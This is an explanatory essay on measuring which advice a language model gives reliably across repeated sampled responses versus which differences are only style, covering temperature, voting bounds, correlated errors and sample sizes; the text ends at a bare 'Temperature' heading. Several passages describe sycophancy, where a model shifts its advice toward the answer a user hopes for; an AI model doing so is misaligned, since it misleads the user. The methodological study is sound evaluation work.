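# Separating a language model's consistent intent from stylistic variation across sampled responses

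## What is being separated, and why one answer is not enough

If a user asks a large language model the same question twenty times, the answers will usually differ in length, tone and wording, and sometimes in what they recommend. Separating consistent intent from stylistic variation means working out which advice or claims the model gives reliably across those answers, and which differences only affect how the answers are written.

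Take an invented case. A user with six months of savings asks whether to leave a salaried job to start a business. Four possible answers:

- "Not yet. Six months is thin. Save a year's expenses first."
- "What an exciting idea, and you've clearly thought hard about it! My one worry is the cushion, because six months goes quickly when nothing is coming in. I'd stay in the job a little longer, build up to a year of savings, and work on the business at weekends until then."
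- "Recommendation: defer resignation. Current reserves cover six months; twelve are advisable before forgoing a salary."
- "Yes, go. Six months is enough to find out if anyone will pay. You can always get another job."

The first three answers give the same advice. A quick reader could easily miss this because the second opens so enthusiastically that it feels like a yes, and because the first and fourth, both short and blunt, differ only in their advice.

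Now suppose a neutral prompt gives the savings figure and asks the question without hinting at the answer the user hopes for, and someone collects 20 responses to it. In this hypothetical sample, the advice is "not yet" in 13 responses, "yes" in 5, and "it depends" in 2. If these counts matched the model's true rates, a person who asked only once would have a 35% chance of getting advice other than the model's most common answer.

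### Content and style

A response, or sample, is one complete answer drawn from the model for one prompt. Its content is its stance, recommendation, decision or claims. Its style is whatever can change while the content stays the same: length, tone, format, wording. The basic picture is then

$$\text{prompt} \rightarrow (\text{content}, \text{style}) \rightarrow \text{text}$$

and the problem is that only the text is visible. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) draws nearly the same line within a single response, under the names "intent" and "phrasing". The picture is a device for analysis. Nothing in it requires the model to settle on "not yet" before it starts writing.

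The line between intent and style is not always sharp. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models and found that they constantly talked about the "diversity" or "similarity" of outputs but had no shared way of measuring either. One researcher had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied widely, but the boy was always named Joe and the dog Fido, and the researcher wondered whether the stories counted as similar. The same problem arises with the job question, where "I'd probably wait" might be a politer way of saying "wait" or a weaker recommendation. Someone has to decide which before counting anything, and the right decision depends on the purpose. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, points out that factual and reasoning tasks penalise differences in meaning but tolerate surface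 differences, whereas in creative writing people value variety in expression.

Style can be very stable across responses, so stability alone doesn't distinguish it from content. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, warns that GPT-6 Astra tends toward detailed, formatted responses and may repeat certain phrases across sessions. A method that looked only for whatever recurs in 20 responses from such a model would return its bullet points and stock phrases along with its advice. Separating intent from style therefore requires finding out both what is stable and which of the stable things are content.

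### How one prompt yields many responses

A model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random in proportion to them. The chosen token joins the text, and the next step takes it into account. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$, the probabilities are

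$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}}$$

where $t$ is the temperature, a number that controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. If two tokens were the only candidates and had scores of 2 and 1 (an illustration again), the better one would win 73% of the time at $t = 1$, 88% at $t = 0.5$ and 62% at $t = 2$.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The number of possible responses is enormous: Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ different sequences of only 20 tokens. Any particular wording of a long answer is therefore very unlikely, including the wordings that carry the model's usual advice. What can be likely is the content, because its probability is a sum over every text that carries it:

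$$P(\text{content } c \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{texts } y \text{ with content } c} P(y \mid \text{prompt})$$

Repeated sampling estimates this quantity. The 13 "not yet" responses give an estimate of 13/20, or 65%, even if all 13 are worded differently.

Small differences also grow as a response continues. Once a response begins with "Yes", the tokens that follow will mostly support that answer, so one random draw at the start can determine the advice. Hydari and Iqbal describe the same effect in AI agents (systems that use a model to take actions), where one sampled token can lead to a different search query or program edit.

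One problem with setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the highest-scoring token, is that the resulting answer may not carry the most likely content. Suppose the opening word settles the advice. At ordinary settings, 25% of responses say "yes", and all of them open with "Yes". Another 65% say "not yet", but they open in thirteen different ways, at 5% each. The remaining 10% say "it depends". "Yes" is then the most likely opening, so at temperature zero the model would recommend quitting every time, even though it does so in only a quarter of its responses at ordinary settings.

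The other objection is that temperature zero does not guarantee the same output each time. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls the setting deterministic only "at least theoretically", and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why outputs can still vary in practice. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the order of addition depends on the shape of the batch. When two tokens are almost tied, a change in the last digit can reverse their ranking. Rounding also changes the probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds the effect negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model was already uncertain.

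In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) measured how often the text varies across repeated runs. At temperature zero, the number of distinct outputs from gpt-4o-mini was 24% of the number of runs, or about seven different texts in thirty. At a temperature of 0.7, it was 98.7%. The study comes from one author at a small company and covers two small, now old models. It counts any change of wording as a difference, so it measures variation in the text but not whether the advice changed.

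Many current models no longer let users choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets a non-default temperature returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. OpenAI tells developers to remove the parameter from requests to its GPT-6 models unless they switch reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. AWS's model page *Claude Opus 4.7* adds that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical responses. Anyone studying these models therefore has to work with the variation they produce by default.

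### Chance, wording and the user

Two responses to an identical prompt differ because of chance in the sampling. This is the easiest source of difference to deal with, since more samples give a better estimate of how often each piece of content appears. But the whole prompt has to be identical, including the parts the user does not see. Hydari and Iqbal note that memory, retrieved documents and hidden instructions all enter the model's input, so a person who asks the job question on Monday and again on Friday in an app with a memory may not have sent the same prompt twice.

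The wording of a prompt can also shift the probabilities, even when its meaning stays the same. "Should I quit my job to start a business?" and "Would it be wise to leave my position and found a company?" are wording variants because they mean the same thing and give the same information about the user. When Nicholson swapped in synonyms and made other small changes to the prompts, the share of distinct texts from gpt-4o-mini at temperature zero rose from 24% to 57%. Some of that rise is surely harmless, since a reworded prompt can lead to a reworded answer with the same meaning. But if "not yet" appeared in 13 of 20 responses to one wording and in 6 of 20 responses to the other (invented numbers), the first result alone would have reflected the prompt's wording more than the model.

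Advice can also change with what the prompt reveals about the person asking. A user who adds "I've already drafted my resignation letter and I can't wait" is asking the same question but showing which answer they hope for. If the advice moves toward that answer without new evidence, the shift is sycophancy, which Dhingra describes as over-alignment with the beliefs or framing that a user expresses. A shift is justified when the user supplies a fact that bears on the decision, such as that a partner's salary covers the rent.

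Sampling more responses to one prompt reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance. Two thousand responses to the excited user's message would give a precise estimate of how the model answers excited users, but any effect the excitement has on the advice would be present in all of them.

### Three questions for the same twenty responses

People collect repeated samples for different reasons. Some want the correct answer. Self-consistency voting, for example, takes the most common final answer as the best guess at the right one. This makes sense for arithmetic, but the job question may have no correct answer, and 13 votes out of 20 for staying are not evidence that the user should stay.

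Others want to know how uncertain the model is. Semantic entropy, a measure from Kuhn and colleagues on which *Intent Factored Generation* builds, groups responses that mean the same thing and computes how widely the probability spreads over the groups. For the illustrative split of 13, 5 and 2 the entropy is

$$-(0.65 \ln 0.65 + 0.25 \ln 0.25 + 0.10 \ln 0.10) \approx 0.86$$

in natural units, against a maximum of 1.10 for three equally common answers. That is a useful number, but it would be exactly the same for a model with 13 "yes", 5 "not yet" and 2 "it depends". Two models that give opposite advice can be equally uncertain.

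Neither figure shows what a model reliably expresses. Finding that out means identifying which content is common across samples and across more than one prompt, whether or not the content is correct. A model can reliably express a falsehood, or its answers to a question can be so divided that it has no reliable answer. Most methods for handling repeated samples come from work on correctness or uncertainty, so they need some adaptation for this purpose.

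*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) comes closer. It asks a model each question five times and defines consistency as the share of runs that give the most common answer, which would be 0.65 in the job example. The score is simple and easy to interpret, but it describes repeated runs of one query under identical conditions, at a low temperature (0.2) that tends to make answers more similar. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer if the question were reworded.

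Real models may often be less divided than the one in the example. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked a model to answer opinion-survey questions as a particular persona, 50 times for each pairing of persona and question. In 57 of 100 pairings, all 50 answers were the same, and in 80, the most common answer made up more than 90% of the responses. Choosing from a list of survey options is a narrower task than giving open-ended advice, so these figures may not carry over. They do suggest that repeating a prompt will sometimes produce no disagreement to study, and that the harder part of the problem will then lie in the prompts.

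### What "consistent intent" means

Consistent intent is the content that a model expresses with high probability across samples and across a stated range of prompts. The investigator chooses and reports both the probability threshold and the range. In the example, "not yet" leads in 13 of 20 responses to one neutral prompt, which makes it a candidate for consistent intent. It remains only a candidate until someone has tried other wordings and other users.

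The definition describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the model wants the user to keep the job, believes that six months is too little, or has a plan that its sentences serve. It also doesn't refer to what the developer intended. Someone who thinks that language models have beliefs and someone who thinks the idea is confused can therefore look at the same responses and agree on the consistent intent. The result is specific to the model's version, settings and hidden instructions, and may change if any of these change.

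### Who needs the answer

Auditors of a model's character need to separate intent from style because claims such as "this model is cautious about people's money" describe a pattern. Anecdotes are poor evidence for such claims. Reif and colleagues cite earlier work in which people writing prompts stopped once they had seen the behaviour they wanted a single time, or gave up on a promising prompt after one failure. The researchers Reif's team interviewed knew this danger and commonly looked at five to ten outputs. Before she could query the model with code, one of them had her husband and a graduate student run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find its rare behaviours.

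The problem is worse when comparing two models. One interviewee complained to Reif and colleagues that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B". If the true rates in the job example were 65%, 25% and 10%, two responses from the same model would give different advice about half the time ($1 - 0.65^2 - 0.25^2 - 0.10^2 \approx 0.51$). Comparing one answer from each of two models would therefore show a difference about half the time even if both models had these same rates.

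The third group checks models against a behavioural specification, a document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. Suppose the specification says that the model should not urge users into risky financial decisions based on little information. A single "yes" shows that the model can break this rule, but not how often it does, and a single "not yet" does not show that it complies. For this group, the 5 "yes" responses may matter more than the other 15, and a summary that kept only the majority's advice would leave out the evidence that the model can break the rule.

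## The assumptions under which aggregation recovers intent

Aggregation is any rule that turns several responses into one account of their content. The simplest rule is a vote, which labels the advice in each of the 20 responses to the job question and reports the most common label. That label describes the model's consistent intent only if the labels capture content and leave out style, and the most common advice in this sample is also the most common across the stated range of prompts.

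Aggregation recovers a model's intent only under certain assumptions, and collecting more responses does not guarantee that they hold. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data would reveal it. If the assumptions fail, two thousand responses may reveal the intent no better than twenty.

### When variation separates content from style

The most exact result on separating content from style comes from computer vision, in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021). The paper studies a common way of training neural networks on unlabelled images. A program takes a photograph, makes an altered copy by cropping it or shifting its colours, and trains the network to give both versions nearly the same internal description. Ideally the network keeps what the two versions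 have in common, such as a horse, and discards the crop and the colours.

In symbols, each image $x$ comes from hidden content variables $c$ and style variables $s$ through a fixed function $f$. The altered copy has the same content and possibly a different style:

$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$$

The theorem requires $f$ to be smooth and invertible, so that each image corresponds to exactly one combination of content and style. Style may depend on content, but every combination of the two must be possible.

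The network is a function $g$ that turns an image into a list of numbers, one for each content variable. Training looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

The first term is the average squared distance between the descriptions of the two versions. A network could bring it to zero by giving every image the same description, so the second term subtracts the entropy of the descriptions, which is larger when they are more spread out.

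Given unlimited pairs, any smooth function that minimises this expression satisfies $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. This property, called block-identifiability, means that the description $g(x)$ holds all the information about content and nothing else, though possibly in an unfamiliar code. For example, a method that sorted the 20 job responses correctly into three piles, but labelled the piles 1, 2 and 3, would have recovered the advice in this sense. Someone would still have to read a response from each pile to learn which one was "not yet".

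The proof is by contradiction. A minimising network gives both versions of an image the same description in practically every pair. Suppose the description depended on some style variable, such as hue. Hue changes in some of the pairs, so the two descriptions would differ in some of them, and the network would not be a minimiser. This argument fails for a style variable that never changes, so the theorem requires every style variable to have some chance of changing between versions, though none needs to change often or on its own.

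In simulations, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that the learned description accounted for at least 98% of the variation in content. When they made style depend on content, the description also accounted for 80% of the variation in style. This need not be a failure, because content then helps predict style. If a model's tone is usually cheerful when its answer is "yes", for example, anyone who knows the answer can make a good guess at the tone.

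### Habits that never vary

If every response to the job question opens with a compliment, the theorem's condition is not met. Comparing responses cannot show whether the compliment is content or style, and further samples will contain it too.

The image experiments show what can then go wrong. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered pictures of objects from seven classes, such as teapots and hares, and first altered them only by cropping, which leaves colours unchanged. The trained network's description predicted background colour perfectly, with a score of 1.00, but object class poorly, with a score of 0.28. When they added colour distortion, the score for background colour fell to 0.01 and the score for class rose to 0.97.

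Repeated sampling changes an answer's wording and, to some extent, its length, but leaves habits such as using bullet points in place. To find out whether the advice in the answer depends on the bullet points, an investigator needs responses without them, for instance from a prompt that asks for plain prose.

### Where the theorem does not fit text

The theorem assumes that both versions have the same content. A cropped photograph of a horse still shows a horse, but two responses to one prompt may differ in content. In the job example, about half of all pairs would contain conflicting advice. Treating each pair as two views of the same content would wrongly classify the advice as style, because it varies, and the compliment that opens every response as content.

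One way around this is to make the pairs deliberately, by rewriting a response in a different tone or at a different length while keeping its advice. The quality of the pairs then depends on the quality of the rewriting.

The proof's mathematical assumptions also fit sampled responses poorly. It covers continuous variables, such as an angle or a hue, whereas "not yet" and "yes" are categories. Von Kügelgen and colleagues believe that their results hold more broadly, but they don't prove it. They also assume an unlimited supply of pairs drawn from many images, and a known number of content variables. Twenty responses yield only 190 pairs, all about one question, and nobody knows in advance how many pieces of content a long answer contains. Invertibility is doubtful as well, because phrases such as "I'd probably wait" are ambiguous.

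In the image model, content may affect style, but style does not affect content. In text, however, an enthusiastic opening can make "yes" more likely later in the same response, so asking for a different tone may change the advice too.

The logic of the proof carries over to text. Comparing responses can show that a feature is not part of the content only if the feature varies while the content stays the same.

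### What a vote converges to

Each response is generated from the same prompt with new random draws, so the responses are independent given that prompt. If they are sorted correctly by their advice, regardless of style, then as their number grows, the share giving each kind of advice approaches the probability of that advice under the prompt, and the vote converges on the most probable advice.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a bound on how quickly this happens. If there are $M$ possible answers and the leading one is ahead of every rival by at least $\theta$ in probability, a vote over $n$ independent samples picks the leader with probability at least

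$$1 - (M-1)\,e^{-n\theta^2/2}$$

Aksu states this for a correct answer, but the algebra holds for any answer that is more likely than each alternative. In the job example, $M = 3$ and $\theta = 0.65 - 0.25 = 0.40$, so the lower bound is 60% for 20 responses, 96% for 50 and 99.9% for 100. The bound is cautious, since a normal approximation puts the true chance at about 97% for 20 responses.

Voting is a good way to find the model's most probable answer to a particular prompt, but it doesn't show whether the prompt distorted that answer. Sycophancy is a bias shared by all the samples, so averaging doesn't remove it.

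Jury theorists have long worked on a similar problem. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem holds that if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability of a correct majority approaches certainty as the jury grows. Real jurors are not independent, and later authors tried to allow for that. Kaniovski describes early models in which an opinion leader influences the other votes, or in which earlier votes change the odds of later ones. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, extended the theorem to jurors whose votes are correlated and who differ in competence.

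Separately sampled responses have no influence on one another, so a model with an opinion leader is a poor match for them. A much closer one comes from Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. They point out that in a courtroom the truth reaches the jurors only through a shared body of evidence:

$$\text{truth} \rightarrow \text{evidence} \rightarrow \text{votes}$$

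Under this model, as the jury grows, the probability that the majority is correct converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is typically below 1. Depending on the standard of proof, even an arbitrarily large jury may therefore be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

For sampled responses, the prompt corresponds to the evidence and the model's consistent intent corresponds to the truth. Sampling indefinitely from one prompt, picked at random from the stated range, recovers the consistent intent only if the model's usual answer is also its most common answer to that prompt.

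### The floor and the effective sample size

Aksu expresses this limit as a formula. Let $S$ be everything the responses share, such as the wording of the prompt. For simplicity, count each response as either "not yet" or something else. Let $p(S)$ be the probability of "not yet" given $S$, and let $p$ be its average over the whole range of prompts. Suppose $p$ is above one half, so that "not yet" is the answer the vote should return.

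For any particular $S$, the share of "not yet" responses approaches $p(S)$ as $n$ grows. The majority therefore ends up wrong whenever $p(S)$ is below one half. Leaving aside exact ties, this gives

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P(\text{majority wrong}) = P\!\left(p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The right-hand side is a floor under the error rate, and it doesn't depend on the number of responses.

Suppose the job question has five wordings. The model says "not yet" 80% of the time under four of them and 30% of the time under the fifth. The average is 70%, so "not yet" is the most common answer overall. An investigator who picks one wording at random and samples only from it has a one in five chance of picking the wording that reverses the result, so the error rate will be 20% even with a very large sample.

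A shared cause creates a floor only when it changes which answer is most common. If the fifth wording produced "not yet" 60% of the time, every wording would have the same majority answer, and a large enough sample would reveal it under any of them.

Even without a floor, a shared cause makes the estimated share less precise. Score each response 1 for "not yet" and 0 otherwise. A single score has variance $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$. Let $\gamma$ be the correlation between two responses to the same prompt when the prompt itself is a random draw from the range, which works out as $\gamma = \text{Var}(p(S))/\sigma^2$. The average score $\bar{X}$ of $n$ responses to one prompt contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, so

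$$\text{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\gamma\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\gamma\bigr]$$

With fully independent responses the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. The effective sample size is the number of independent responses that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

For $\gamma = 0.1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $1{,}000/100.9$, or about 10. As $n$ increases, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\gamma$, so a million more responses would not raise it above 10.

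In the example with five wordings, the variance of $p(S)$ is $0.8 \times 0.1^2 + 0.2 \times 0.4^2 = 0.04$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, so $\gamma$ is about 0.19. Twenty responses to a single wording are therefore equivalent to about 4.3 independent ones. If the investigator had instead drawn a wording at random for each response, all 20 would have counted as independent.

Samples from a fixed prompt are still independent, so $\gamma$ is zero and all thousand responses count when estimating how the model answers that exact prompt. The correlation matters when generalising from one prompt to others.

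### How far models share their errors

Most measurements of shared causes come from questions with known answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions at temperature zero. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so two models guessing among them would agree only a third of the time.

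The hardest questions suggest some reasons. A few depended on a document that the prompt didn't include or on a court ruling too recent for the training data. In others, the right option was "both" or "none of the above", but the models tended to choose a concrete option.

A majority vote of the 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was well above their average accuracy of about 0.75, so it would help someone who didn't know in advance which model was best. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong, but they are right that the models fail together. If 15 models with that average accuracy had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors removed most of the possible gain from voting.

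They also report that, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, and they take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because fifteen random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time ($1 - 0.75^{15}$).

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared polling several models with resampling one. Averaged over five sets of mathematics and science problems, the correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for different models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. These correlations are across problems. Two samples from one model tend to fail on the same problems, even though they are independent on any given problem. By the formula for effective sample size, a correlation of 0.68 limits any number of samples from one model to the equivalent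 of about 1.5 independent ones. For models from different families, the limit is about 2.1.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a vote over 32 samples from one model scored 43.3%, and a vote over single answers from four models scored 70.0%, a difference of 8 problems. Some of the difference could come from the other models being stronger, so Liu also compared panels with the same average accuracy. In that comparison, using different models raised the score by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Most of the evidence that mixing models helps at equal accuracy therefore comes from one set of 30 problems.

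Models from different families can also agree unanimously on a wrong answer, as they did on 6 of the 198 GPQA questions. Liu read the six cases and found that two were grading mistakes and the other four looked like shared conventions. In one of the four, every model gave an energy per mole where the answer key had it per gram.

Polling several models makes sense for finding the right answer, but not for finding one model's consistent intent. If three other models all told the user to quit, that wouldn't show how reliably the first one answers "not yet". An error that a model makes under every wording and with every user belongs in an accurate account of its intent. A shared prompt can mislead this kind of study, because it can push every response the same way.

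### How much of the variation comes from wording

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, developed a way to measure the prompt's influence. They used questions that call for a numerical estimate, in areas such as personal finance and transport. They created 12 versions of each question, changing the details so that each asked for something different. They then phrased every version in ten ways by translating it through several other languages and back into English, and requested 25 responses to each prompt.

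Write $v$ for the model's answer, $I$ for what the user wants to know and $q$ for the exact prompt. The total variance of the answers splits into three parts:

$$\text{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\text{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[v \mid I]\bigr)}_{\text{intent}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[v \mid q] \mid I)\bigr]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}(v \mid q)\bigr]}_{\text{residual}}$$

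The first part comes from differences between requests, the second from different phrasings of the same request, and the third from differences between responses to an identical prompt. Dividing each part by the total gives three shares that add up to one.

"Intent" here means the user's intent. A high intent share shows that the model's answers change when the user asks for something different, but not what the model reliably expresses, which is what "consistent intent" has meant so far.

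To illustrate the calculation, suppose two users ask the job question, each in two wordings. One has six months of savings and the other has three years. The model says "not yet" to the first user in 80% of responses under one wording and 50% under the other. For the second user, the figures are 25% and 5%. If we score "not yet" as 1 and everything else as 0, the total variance is 0.24. The difference between the users' situations accounts for 26% of it, wording for 7% and the residual for 67%. For advice that falls into several categories, Kunievsky and Evans use entropy instead of variance and obtain three parts in the same way.

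The study tested five models from the Llama and Gemma families. The intent share was about 20% in the two small Llama models and about 50% in the three larger models. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. The small models had a low wording share mainly because so much of their variation was random, so a low wording share alone does not show that a model is reliable. All five models are now old, and the tasks were numerical estimates, so the percentages may not carry over to advice from current models. Human checks found that the paraphrases largely preserved the meaning, but some may have changed it slightly, which would make the intent share harder to separate from the wording share.

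For a study of consistent intent, the useful version keeps the user's request fixed and varies only the wording, so the intent part disappears. With answers scored 0 or 1, the wording share becomes $\text{Var}(p(S))/\sigma^2$, which equals $\gamma$. In the example with five wordings, the wording share is 19% and the residual is 81%. Measuring the wording share therefore also shows how little is gained by drawing more responses to a single wording.

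The following table lists the assumptions behind using a vote over labelled responses to find a model's consistent intent.

| Assumption | What breaks it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a response determines its content. | A hedge such as "I'd probably wait" fits two labels. | Have two people label the same responses separately, then compare. |
| Responses treated as versions of each other have the same content. | Repeated samples give different advice. | Label the advice first, and compare style only within each label. |
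| Every feature of style varies somewhere in the sample. | Every response has a compliment or bullet points. | List the features that never vary, then request responses without them. |
| Any advice can appear in any style. | "Yes" always comes with enthusiasm. | Count how often each kind of advice appears in each tone and length, and look for combinations that never occur. |
| Style does not change content. | An enthusiastic opening makes "yes" more likely. | Request different tones and compare how often each kind of advice appears. |
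| Responses are independent given the prompt. | The system has a memory, or its hidden instructions change during the study. | Start a new session for each response, and compare early responses with late ones. |
| One kind of advice leads clearly. | Two kinds are nearly tied. | Draw a second batch and see whether the same advice leads. |
| The prompt leaves the model's usual advice in the lead. | The wording is loaded, or the user hints at the hoped-for answer. | Try other wordings, and pairs of prompts that differ only in which opinion the user states. |
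| Different wordings ask the same question. | A paraphrase adds or drops a fact. | Ask people who have not seen the responses whether the prompts mean the same thing. |

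## Drawing the samples: number, temperature and wording

To find out whether a model reliably tells the user to keep the job, an investigator must decide how many responses to collect, how many wordings of the prompt to spread them over and which sampling settings to use.

### How many responses

Suppose that, under one wording, the model says "not yet" with probability 0.65 and "yes" the rest of the time. For an odd number $n$ of responses, the chance that "not yet" wins the vote is

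$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.65^k\, 0.35^{\,n-k}$$

If the model says "not yet" 65% of the time, the chance that most of the sampled responses say it is 0.76 for 5 responses, 0.89 for 15 and 0.99 for 51. A smaller lead requires many more responses. For a 95% chance of finding the right majority, 3 responses are enough if the model says "not yet" 90% of the time, but it takes about 27 at 65% and about 270 at 55%.

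Measuring the size of the lead takes many more responses than finding the leader. If the true rate is 65%, the share in 20 responses has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35/20} \approx 0.11$. Thirteen "not yet" responses out of 20 are therefore compatible with true rates from about 44% to 86%. If the threshold for consistent intent is 60%, an investigator can't tell from these 20 responses whether the model meets it. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 350 responses.

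### Answers that a small sample misses

If the model gives some piece of advice with probability $q$, the probability that none of $n$ responses contains it is $(1-q)^n$. Advice that appears 5% of the time is absent from 36% of samples of 20 responses. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 responses, or 299 if the advice appears 1% of the time. Checks of a model against a behavioural specification should use sample sizes based on these figures.

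McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, studied how small samples affect semantic entropy. They use a simple model in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. With five meanings, the rarest has a probability of 8.8%, and a sample of ten misses one of the five on average. Missing meanings make the responses look less varied than they are, so entropy computed from a small sample tends to be too low.

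Their remedy is to estimate the semantic alphabet size, which is the total number of distinct meanings the model can produce for a prompt. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to see. One of their methods, the Good-Turing estimator, uses the number of categories that appear exactly once. If $n$ responses contain $k$ meanings, $f_1$ of which appear once, the estimated total is

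$$\frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

Suppose ten responses to the job question contain six "not yet", two "yes", one "it depends" and one "ask for unpaid leave". Then $k = 4$ and $f_1 = 2$, and the estimate is 5, which suggests that one kind of advice is still missing. This estimate may well be too low, because the calculation treats the unseen kinds as about as common as the seen ones, and they are probably rarer.

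The formula fails when every response has a different meaning, because it then divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, based on how strongly the responses imply one another, and take the larger of the two where both exist. They tested five models of up to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions, using the entropy of 100 responses as the standard. Correcting for the estimated alphabet size brought the ten-response estimate closer to that standard in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For one Mistral model on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. The correction can overshoot when a very rare meaning appears early.

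None of this reveals what the missing answers are, so anyone looking for a rare "yes" still has to draw more responses or find a better way to search.

### More responses or more wordings

Now suppose the investigator uses $K$ wordings and collects $m$ responses to each. Let $\sigma_p^2$ be the variance between wordings in the average score, and $\sigma_s^2$ the variance between responses to the same wording. The overall average then has variance

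$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{Km}$$

Extra responses to the same wordings shrink only the second term. The following table compares four ways of allocating 40 responses, using illustrative values of $\sigma_p^2 = 0.04$ and $\sigma_s^2 = 0.16$, which are close to those in the earlier example with five wordings.

| Wordings | Responses to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.21 |
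| 4 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.071 |

One response to each of 40 wordings gives the most precise average, but it can't separate variation due to wording from variation due to chance. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides variance between test items and prompts, with no separate part for chance, so it treats its figure for prompts as an upper bound. Wordings also take work, because someone has to check that each one asks the same question. If preparing a wording takes as much work as $c$ responses, the best number of responses per wording for a fixed amount of work is $\sqrt{c\,\sigma_s^2/\sigma_p^2}$. With $c = 10$ and the values above, that is about 6.

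The formula assumes that the wordings are a random sample from a much larger range. If the stated range contains eight wordings and the study uses all eight, the first term is zero.

The effect of prompt wording varies a great deal. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had models sort value items repeatedly. Three runs were enough for fairly stable estimates of how the values relate to one another. But GPT-5.1's average rankings of the items correlated only weakly across prompt wordings, at 0.10 with temperature zero and 0.30 with temperature 0.7.

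Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found much smaller effects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and terms involving the prompt made up 2.7% of the variance in the overall score. In a safety test where other models judged the responses, the wording of the judges' instructions alone contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judges contributed 43.8%. Because the test didn't reword the user's question, it is weak evidence about the effect of doing so. Multiple-choice questions with a right answer also leave less room for wording to matter than a question about quitting a job.

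How much of the variation comes from the prompt and how much from repeated sampling depends on what the investigator measures, even for the same responses. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 responses to each. Prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and repeated sampling for 11%. For the number of ideas in a response, prompts accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. Some prompts added an example or assigned the model a creative persona, so the 36% isn't an estimate of the effect of rewording alone.

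Messing recommends a small pilot study to estimate how much variance comes from each source before drawing the remaining samples. For the job question, the pilot could draw five responses to each of five wordings. The variance between the five averages will overstate $\sigma_p^2$ because each average also contains chance variation, but subtracting $\sigma_s^2/m$ corrects for this. Messing also requires wording variants to keep the task, the inserted material, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring the same, so a prompt that asks for a one-word answer is a separate condition.

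### Temperature

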